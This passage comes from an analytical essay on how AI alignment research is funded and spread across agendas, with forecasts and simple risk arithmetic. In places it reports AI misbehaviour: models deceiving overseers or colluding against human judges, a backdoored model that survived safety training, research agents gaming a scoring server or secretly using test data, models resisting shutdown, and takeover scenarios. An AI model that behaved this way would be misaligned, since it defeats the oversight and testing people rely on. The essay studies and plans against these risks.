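| Filters and monitors for models in use | More than 100 |
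| Tests for dangerous abilities | More than 100 |
| Guaranteed Safe AI | 10–100 |
| Control of models that may be misaligned | 5–50 |
| Weak models supervising strong ones | 2–20 |
| Scientist AI, a system designed to have no goals | 1–10 |

The figures can't be added up to get a total headcount, because one person can work on several agendas, but the field is clearly lopsided. Arb Research gave estimates for eight agendas in its theory section, and the highest figures add up to only 73 people. The difference is partly commercial, because training from feedback makes a chatbot more useful as well as safer. Companies would employ many of those 500 people even if they had no interest in superintelligence.

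Arb Research also judged how hard a version of the alignment problem some agendas were meant to solve. It classed control and reverse engineering as work for the worst case, in which models may be deceptive from the start. The case for adjusting models through feedback assumes a much easier problem, in which, among other things, AI progresses smoothly and dangerous abilities are harder to develop than alignment. Far more people are preparing for the easier of Anthropic's scenarios than for the hardest ones. That division might be right if the easier scenarios are much more likely, but nobody decided on it.

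The review is probably least reliable for neglected work, because it mainly covers published research. A commenter from AE Studio pointed out that the review had given invented titles to three works listed under the company's agenda, although the links led to real research. The current version has the correct titles.

### Who pays and who decides

Companies pay for most work on training from feedback and decide how much of it to do. Outside funders have more influence over the smaller agendas. In 2025 Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, expected to spend about $40 million in five months on a list of research areas it had drawn up with its technical advisers, according to its *A Call for AI Safety Research*. An announcement of the programme lists 21 areas. The planned spending was a large increase on the year before, when Open Philanthropy funded only about $12 million of technical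 alignment and oversight projects, according to an estimate in Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

The British government's Alignment Project made grants of £50,000 to £1 million, according to the UK government, and some recipients could also get computing power and advice. The average grant was roughly £450,000. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) chose areas because it thought the AI safety community underrated them. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* divides the problem into stopping AI systems from doing dangerous things even if they try, and designing systems that don't try. It then lists questions for specialists in each discipline, starting with the most theoretical.

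This is a real attempt at diversification, though the selection process may have limited it. UK AISI shortlisted 101 proposals, partly for feasibility and "actionability", and then helped the applicants explain more clearly how their work would reduce risk. That probably improved the proposals, but it may also have favoured ideas that were easy to explain to the institute's staff, a bias that Krakovna's lottery was meant to avoid.

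Schmidt Sciences' *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* also offered larger grants, with up to $1 million in one tier and $1 million to $5 million or more in another, for projects lasting one to three years. But the largest public investment, ARIA's £59 million for Safeguarded AI, went to one design and is more than twice the total of all the Alignment Project grants.

Funding could be a shared weakness. Arb Research names Coefficient Giving, under its old or new name, as a funder of more than 20 agendas. These agendas use very different methods, but many could lose money at once if that one organisation changed its priorities. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft also support the Alignment Project, so companies have some influence over outside funding.

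A long list of research topics doesn't show whether the methods for studying them share technical weaknesses. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, for example, arranges much of its agenda by stages of engineering, such as specifying what a system is for, building it and verifying that it works. A funder could support a project at every stage, and every one might depend on people being able to judge the system's answers.

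### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

A shared failure condition is a circumstance in which several safety techniques fail together. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, looked for such conditions among seven techniques. They posted a first version in October 2025 and knew of no earlier work devoted to the question.

Three of the techniques train a model through feedback, which comes from people in the first, an AI system following written principles in the second, and a weaker model in the third. In a fourth, debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, on the theory that the truth is easier to defend. Representation engineering finds patterns inside a network that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then strengthens or weakens them. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into pieces that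 weaker AI systems can do. Developers then train a stronger system on the combined results and repeat the process. The last technique, Scientist AI, is a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for a system that explains the world and answers questions but pursues no goals of its own.

Dung and Mai considered seven conditions for each technique, making 49 pairs. For each pair, they judged whether the condition would give the technique a "non-negligible chance" of failing, reasoning from how the technique works and from published results. For example, AI systems can't make human feedback fail by colluding with one another, because only people give the feedback, but they could make AI feedback fail if the system giving it colluded with the system in training.

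| Condition | Techniques that could fail | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the technique's cost | Scientist AI, amplification | Debate |
| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | All three kinds of feedback, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models begin deceiving people early in training | All three kinds of feedback, representation engineering | None |
| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weaker-model feedback, debate | Scientist AI |
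| Training on a narrow task causes bad behaviour elsewhere | All three kinds of feedback, debate | None |
| Judging an answer is about as hard as producing it | All three kinds of feedback, debate | None |
| Models generalise from alignment training in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI | None |

The fifth condition comes from an experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code. The models then behaved badly in many unrelated areas. Developers could cause such behavior by accident.

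The techniques that companies are most likely to use are also the ones most likely to fail together. In the table, 27 of the 49 pairs are possible failures and three are unclear. The three kinds of feedback share five conditions under which they could fail, and they are cheap because developers can add them to their existing training. Scientist AI and amplification share fewer weaknesses with the rest, but a company that used them would probably have to accept a less capable product or much higher costs.

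Arb Research's figures make this more worrying. Its review estimates that more than 500 people work on adjusting models through feedback and similar training, and no more than 10 on Scientist AI. It has no separate entry for amplification. The two studies use different categories, so the comparison is rough, but most of the people seem to be working on the approaches whose weaknesses overlap most.

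### How far to trust the table

Dung and Mai call their analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain", and their paper isn't fully consistent. The table marks amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but according to the text it may be prone to both. If it is, amplification has four weaknesses instead of two and is a much less attractive alternative. The text also lists capability jumps as a failure condition for Scientist AI, but the table marks this as unclear. One passage describes deception as representation engineering's only weakness, though the table and an earlier passage also list dangerous generalisation.

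The choice of techniques also affects the result. Three of the seven are closely related, so a lot of overlap was almost inevitable. Dung and Mai left out monitoring, safety tests and control, though they recognise these could be valuable additions because they work so differently. A table that included them might look more reassuring, but it would also need a condition for models recognising when they are being tested, which could weaken many of the tests at once.

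The marks in the table don't show how likely a failure is, so a 2 percent chance and a 90 percent chance could get the same mark. Two techniques with the same weakness also needn't fail on the same occasion. Suppose the condition that exposes the weakness arises 10 percent of the time. If it always makes both techniques fail, they fail together 10 percent of the time. If it instead gives each an independent 50 percent chance of failing, they fail together 2.5 percent of the time.

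Techniques with different weaknesses can also fail together. Dung and Mai are hopeful about combining debate with representation engineering, because in their table the only weakness the two share is dangerous generalisation. Debate could fail if AI systems collude, and representation engineering could fail if deception emerges early. These conditions may well occur together, since AI systems that hide their aims from people might also cooperate against a human judge. The combination is worth testing, though the table probably makes it look safer than it is.

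An experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, cited by Dung and Mai, shows that several standard methods can miss the same problem. The model they tested had a "backdoor" that made it misbehave only when its instructions contained a particular trigger. Training from human feedback, training on examples of good behaviour and training against deliberate attacks did not remove it, even together. Because the backdoor was planted deliberately, the experiment doesn't show how often these methods would fail together on a model that nobody had sabotaged.

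### The arithmetic of ten techniques

Safety engineers use the term defence in depth for several protections that can each prevent an accident if the others fail. Nuclear power stations, for example, have reliable reactors, monitoring systems and emergency plans. Dung and Mai show with a simple calculation why this can work so well. Suppose a developer uses ten techniques, each of which fails one time in ten, and a catastrophe happens only if all ten fail. If they fail independently, the chance of catastrophe is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If they always fail together, it is one in ten, the same as with a single technique.

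Neither extreme is realistic. Suppose instead that a common cause defeats every technique with probability *c*, and that otherwise each technique fails independently with probability *q*. With *n* techniques, the chance that they all fail is

*c* + (1 − *c*)*q*ⁿ.

If *c* is 1 percent and *q* is 1/11, each technique still fails one time in ten overall, since 0.01 + 0.99 × 1/11 = 0.1.

| Techniques in use | Chance that all fail if independent | Chance that all fail with a 1% common cause |
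|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1.00% |

The common cause raises the total risk from one in ten billion to about one in a hundred. The second technique helps a great deal and the third helps somewhat, but the other seven add almost nothing. An engineer who tested each technique separately would find a failure rate of one in ten in both columns, and could easily believe that the total risk was one in ten billion.

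Now suppose the developer can add an eleventh technique. One candidate fails only 1 percent of the time, but always when the common cause occurs, so adding it leaves the total risk at about 1 percent. Another fails half the time, but independently of everything else. Adding it cuts the total risk to about 0.5 percent, even though it fails fifty times as often as the first when tested alone. Dung and Mai therefore think funders should often prefer a less reliable technique if it fails in different circumstances from the existing ones.

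Nobody has measured *c* for alignment, and it would be hard to measure before a disaster. The calculation also treats failures as accidents. A misaligned system might search for a way past every protection at once, which could make them all more likely to fail together than any test of ordinary mistakes would suggest.

### Research bets and layers of protection

People use "portfolio" for both a set of research bets and a set of protective layers, but an approach that looks weak has to meet different requirements to be included in each. A research project can fail without hurting anyone if people recognise the failure before they use its results, whereas a protective layer fails while a model is in use.

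A weak research bet, one that will probably produce nothing, may still deserve funding if it could succeed where the main methods fail. Suppose the main methods have an 80 percent chance of producing an adequate solution. A new project that resembles them has a 30 percent chance of success overall, but only a 2 percent chance if the main methods fail. It adds 0.2 × 0.02, or 0.4 percentage points, to the chance that at least one approach works. An unusual project with a 10 percent chance of success, whether or not the main methods work, adds 2 points, five times as much as the first, even though it is only a third as likely to succeed.

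A weak approach can be useful as one layer of defence if it works some of the time. A monitor that catches half of all sabotage attempts would be a terrible sole defence against a superintelligence, but it could be an excellent addition to feedback training if it caught attempts that the training had failed to prevent. A long-shot research project can't serve as a layer until somebody has made it work, so a company shouldn't count it as a protection, however promising it is.

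Layers also have to fit together. Dung and Mai think developers can easily combine feedback with representation engineering, since both work with the usual way of training models. But debate and amplification depend on a system learning its abilities and its alignment in the same process, and Scientist AI needs a different kind of training altogether, so a developer can't simply combine all seven. One layer may even damage another. If developers train a model using what they find inside it, they may teach it to deceive them more effectively, and their other ways of inspecting it might miss the deception. Competing research projects don't have this problem, because they don't have to run in the same system.

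Some methods are worth developing even if nobody uses them yet. Dung and Mai give the example of a proposed kind of AI agent designed not to resist shutdown. If today's training turned out to produce models that strongly resist shutdown, developers would be much better off with an alternative ready than if they had to start looking for one. A funder would have to maintain such a method for years, which is hard to justify to anyone who judges projects by how much companies use them.

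The most expensive alternatives may need more than small grants. Dung and Mai doubt that private companies will pay for Scientist AI while they compete with one another, and suggest publicly funded missions would be better placed to develop it. A good portfolio could therefore include a mission, as the American wartime research office's did. Companies might still refuse to replace their products with a less capable system, but Bengio and colleagues also propose using Scientist AI as a guardrail that checks the actions of other AI systems. In that role it could be less capable than the product it checked, as long as it caught some of the dangerous actions that feedback training had failed to prevent. Developers could start testing that with a small version.

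## Does a deadline call for concentration?

Scientist AI could take years to grow from a small test into something companies would use, and some researchers don't expect the field to have years. People who share that expectation often argue for a single concentrated effort:

1. AI capable of causing a catastrophe will arrive by some date.
2. Researchers must solve alignment before then.
3. Only a concentrated effort can solve it in time.
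4. Therefore the field should concentrate.

The argument that a deadline calls for concentration often fails because "concentrate" changes meaning partway through. It can mean putting far more money and people into alignment, or choosing one method. The Manhattan Project and Operation Warp Speed worked under extreme time pressure, and both paid for several methods at once. So a deadline can justify a large effort without justifying a narrow one. Anyone who wants to drop a method has to show that it can't be ready in time or that the people working on it would do more good elsewhere.

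### When is the deadline?

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped invent training from human feedback and had just joined OpenAI's board, gave three lectures in Toronto. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he began with the claim he considered most important, that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. He meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and people would be as powerless to stop them as one person is to stop the US military. In an interview that month (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if companies don't slow down. He put the risk of a takeover in that year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent.

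Other well-informed people expect powerful AI to take longer. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) records a conversation between Daniel Kokotajlo, known for predicting that powerful AI will come soon, and Ege Erdil, known for doubting it. Patel's own forecast is in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), and the philosopher Toby Ord's is in *Broad Timelines* (March 2026).

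| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Superintelligence, if companies don't slow down | About 1 in 3 within a year |
| Kokotajlo | An intelligence explosion that makes AI better than any human expert | More than 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | The same event | About 20% before 2029 |
| Patel | Superintelligence | By 2030 |
| Ord | AI that could take over if misaligned, and that doubles the pace of science | As likely before 2038 as after |
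| Erdil | Full automation of work | As likely before 2040 as after |

The forecasts are about different events, so they disagree less than they appear to. Individual forecasters are also very unsure. Ord gave an 80 percent chance that transformative AI would arrive between 3 and 100 years after his forecast. According to Ord, even Kokotajlo gave about a 10 percent chance that AI would take more than 25 years to match top experts at nearly everything.

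The best evidence for an early date is the speed of recent progress. A model's time horizon, as METR measures it, is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that horizons on mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours. That rate is about tenfold growth a year. If the trend continued, models would reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, in November 2027 and more than a working year by the end of 2028.

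In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. The horizons themselves were less certain, and one kind of error could make them wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But at this pace, an error of that size shifts when models reach any given horizon by only about four months.

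A more serious objection is that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. If real horizons were doubling as fast as METR's, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of about 18 months. But Naam finds that the gap is widening, which would make the delay longer. This is a good reason not to infer a date for superintelligence from METR's chart, though it doesn't rule out an early one.

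A mission planner therefore has to work with rough odds for different dates rather than a single date, but those odds are enough to compare ways of spending money.

### Betting on two dates

Suppose transformative AI has a 30 percent chance of arriving in 3 years and a 70 percent chance of arriving in 14. A funder can support projects that take two years or ten. Spending all the money on two-year projects cuts the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points in either case. Spending it all on ten-year projects cuts the chance by 15 points if AI arrives in 14 years, but doesn't help if it arrives in 3. Suppose each kind of project also has diminishing returns, so that half the money achieves about 71 percent (the square root of one half) as much as all of it.

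| What the funder pays for | Benefit if AI arrives in 3 years | Benefit if AI arrives in 14 years | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only two-year projects | 10 points | 10 points | 10 points |
| Only ten-year projects | 0 | 15 points | 10.5 points |
| Half of each | 7.1 points | 17.7 points | 14.5 points |

The mix wins easily, but uncertainty about the date alone wouldn't make it win. If half the money achieved only half as much, the mix would average 10.25 points, less than spending everything on ten-year projects. The mix comes out ahead because returns diminish, as they did in Kitcher's model.

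Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) recommends weighing the odds of each case together with how much good the same effort would do in it, which it calls leverage. A project might do more good if AI comes soon, because fewer other people will have worked on the problem by then. If two-year projects were worth twice as much in the 3-year case, their best share of the budget would rise from about 48 percent to about 60 percent, which would still leave plenty of money for ten-year projects.

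Ord thinks that governments and universities prepare too little for AI that arrives early, but that people who already work on AI risk may prepare too little for AI that arrives late. His example is writing a book, which takes about five years to have an effect. In March he put the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a book kept about 80 percent of the value it would otherwise have had. Someone who accepts Christiano's odds would have to reduce the book's value by more than a third, since Christiano gives that much chance to the first year alone. Ord guessed that if a person's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it would still be the best about half the time after allowing for the risk that AI comes first. In an August interview with Wiblin he still favoured a balanced portfolio, though he agreed that work for the early case is more concrete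 and more neglected.

The funder in the example could instead have everyone do two-year projects now and begin the ten-year projects after three years if AI hasn't arrived by then. The long projects would finish in year 13, a year before the later date. But if AI came in year 12 instead of year 14, they would all finish a year too late. The field would also need people who still knew how to do long projects, and the malaria campaign showed how long it can take to replace them. So even a funder who would prefer to wait has a reason to keep a few long projects going.

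### Work that more people can't speed up

A concentrated effort saves time only if people can share the work. Suppose a project includes some steps that have to happen one after another, taking *s* years, and *w* person-years of work that people can divide among themselves. With *n* people it takes

*s* + *w*/*n* years.

If *s* is 2 and *w* is 20, ten people finish in 4 years, twenty in 3 years, and two hundred in 2.1 years. With AI due in three years, going from ten people to twenty is enough to finish on time, and adding another 180 saves less than a year. If *s* is 4, no number of people can finish on time. Concentrating people on one project therefore decides whether it meets the deadline only if the project is too big for its present staff but can be divided among more people. Some alignment research is like this, such as testing a safeguard against thousands of attacks, but it is much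 less clear that the search for the right concepts can be divided this way.

When work has to be done in sequence, starting early matters more than having many people. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord compares such work to building a skyscraper, where each storey has to wait for the one below. But he was least sure of this consideration. Examples from business suggested that a head start of a couple of years was usually enough, and people who start too early may work on the wrong problem.

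Leike's plan, in which each generation of AI aligns the next, is sequential. If aligning and checking one generation took four months, nine generations would take three years, however many researchers worked on each. AI researchers might shorten every step. Developers could also overlap the steps, as Groves did when he started on full-scale factories without waiting for pilot plants. Groves risked wasting money, but a developer who builds the next system before checking the last one takes the risk that the check is supposed to prevent.

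The rest of Ord's 2014 essay is about when each kind of work is most valuable. He argues that people are "nearsighted" about the future, so research on a specific danger is usually better done later, when they can see what the danger looks like. Changing course, improving people's skills and recruiting more people are better done early. A field that is heading the wrong way, for example, wastes more effort the longer it continues. Ord thought it plausible that specific research done decades too soon had less than a tenth of its later value, while early recruiting or a change of course might be worth ten times as much as ordinary work.

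Ord assumed that most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away. If it is three years away, much of his advice favours research on specific dangers now. Researchers can already study models that are probably similar to the dangerous ones, and a student who starts a doctorate may not finish it in time. There is also less time for recruiting to enlarge the field. Arb Research estimates that AI safety grows by 20 percent a year. At that rate, the field will be 1.7 times as large in 3 years and about 13 times as large in 14.

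If AI takes 14 years, though, the original advice still applies. Ord points out that nobody had built a large language model nine years before he wrote *Broad Timelines*, so today's models may be a poor guide to the ones that matter. Changing course early is valuable on either timeline. If someone had retested the evidence for superposition in 2021, interpretability researchers might have spent the next few years differently. That kind of checking takes few people, so a mission with a three-year deadline could spare them, although its managers might be tempted to cut the checking first.

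Readers of the 2014 essay pointed out that the two kinds of work overlap. One argued that doing interesting research attracts people who want to do it too, while only talking about research attracts people who like to talk. Ord had allowed for some of this, since he thought early research was worthwhile when it helped the field choose a direction, win academic respect or recruit.

### Can AI make breadth cheap?

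The choice between breadth and depth matters most when researchers are scarce. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Jiaxin Wen, Liang Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic write that the company has far more promising research directions than people to pursue them. They built AI agents to do some of the work.

The agents worked on how to train a strong model with only a weaker model to supervise it, the problem Superalignment had posed in 2023. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* explains that the company gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 their own workspaces and a shared forum for their findings. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, each copy began with a deliberately vague direction and could send its methods to a server for scoring. The score was the share of the performance gap recovered, the measure Superalignment had used.

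According to *Claude AARs Beat Humans on Alignment, Fail in Production*, a summary of the experiment, human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. The agents reached 0.97 in five more days, for about $18,000. At about $2,000 per agent, a sponsor could explore a tenth direction for little extra money. If results like this held up in general, the field could try hundreds of ideas that no human had time for.

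The experiment used small Qwen models, and the gains didn't hold up where they would have mattered most to Anthropic. When Anthropic tried the method on Claude Sonnet with its production training, the gain was only half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. The server rewarded the agents for raising a score, which they did very well, but they may have done it by finding something that suited those small models and that particular test.

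In a second experiment, reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), agents built with Claude Opus 4.8 worked on a wider range of problems. Each agent tried to train away one known fault, such as deceiving or flattering users, and tests fixed in advance determined whether the repair had worked. The agents did no better when they started from ideas written by humans, so people may not have to supply the research directions. But this was the easier part of alignment research, because somebody had already identified each fault and built a test for it. The paper also discusses how an agent might cheat by secretly using the test data in a method that passes an automated review.

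Agents are much worse at building the tests. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So for now, AI makes it easier to try many methods against a good test but does little to help build that test. This is a reason to move human researchers towards testing, where they are still hard to replace.

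#### Many copies of one model

Nine copies of Claude aren't nine independent researchers. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that agents with the same weights, training and data will tend to make the same mistakes, and that people will find those mistakes harder to spot than human ones. A company could then collect a great deal of evidence that a dangerous model is safe, even if none of its agents tried to deceive anyone.

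A standard formula shows how little the number of copies may help. Suppose *n* researchers each estimate how safe a model is, and the errors of any two have a correlation of *ρ*. Their average is as reliable as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent estimates. If *ρ* is 0.5, nine copies are worth 1.8 independent researchers, and a thousand copies are worth just under 2. Nobody knows the right value of *ρ* for alignment research. Human researchers' errors are correlated too, since they read the same papers and sometimes believe the same wrong result, but it would be surprising if theirs were as closely correlated as those of identical copies.

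Giving each copy a different starting point helps with part of this. *Autonomous Claude Researchers Unlock Near-Full Model Potential in Lab* reports that the agents needed varied directions to avoid converging on the same ideas. But varied directions may not change how the agents judge what they find. To vary the judgment too, a funder would want to use models from different companies and have people recheck a sample of the results. That would make breadth more expensive again, though still far cheaper than hiring a human for every idea.

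Automation may also bring the deadline closer. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggested that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at the company, although Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes this as a sign that a shortage of computing power has not so far stopped extra AI labour from speeding up research. If so, AI labour could probably speed up alignment research too. But if AI doubles the speed of both alignment research and the research that makes models more powerful, the two will finish in the same order as before, so alignment research improves its chance of finishing first only if it gets a larger share of the AI labour.

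### A due date or a condition

"Solve alignment before transformative AI" can mean two things. It can be a research plan with a due date, like Superalignment's, in which researchers try to finish before transformative AI arrives. The discussion so far has assumed that researchers don't control the deadline, as in this reading. But the phrase can also be a condition on development, under which developers may not build transformative AI until alignment is solved.

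The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, uses the second reading. Its signatories, who include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The statement sets no date and recommends no method. If governments enforced the prohibition, the argument for concentrating would be much weaker, because a slow project could no longer finish too late and researchers could keep a broad portfolio for as long as it took. Friederich and Dung's worry that the language of solving alignment encourages haste applies mainly to the due-date reading.

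Christiano's position combines the two readings. Patel reports that Christiano doesn't give any single current approach better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, and that the hope is that AI systems will work out a solution while they are rapidly improving themselves. That plan leaves very little time for research, and it is a poor reason to bet on one method. But Christiano also wants companies to pause progress on their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise a company might stop at a dangerous moment while a thief continues the work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, describes the pause as lasting until both security and alignment are ready.

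People can test security by hiring experts to break in, though a failed break-in doesn't prove that nobody could succeed. The alignment condition needs an agreed test of success, which the field doesn't have. "Broad scientific consensus" is a test of what scientists believe, and it doesn't specify which scientists count or how many have to agree. Interpretability researchers have already shown that a field can agree on something doubtful. Public support is a separate matter that no experiment can settle, nor should one, since people may refuse a technology that works.

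A condition without a deadline also gives developers as many attempts as they like. If a test wrongly passes an unsafe method 5 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of twenty unsafe methods passes is about 64 percent. Cheap automated research would make it easy to try twenty. The testers would need to keep part of the test secret and run new tests on any method that passed, preferably tests designed by other people.

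Somebody also has to enforce the condition, and a company that applies it only to itself may fall behind. OpenAI's proposed series of limits on capability would apply a similar condition in stages, but rivals would have to agree to it. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about when AI will arrive, but Patel reports that they agree the United States should stop antagonising China if a global treaty will be needed. The United States can start on that without knowing the date, and a treaty would give slow research more time.
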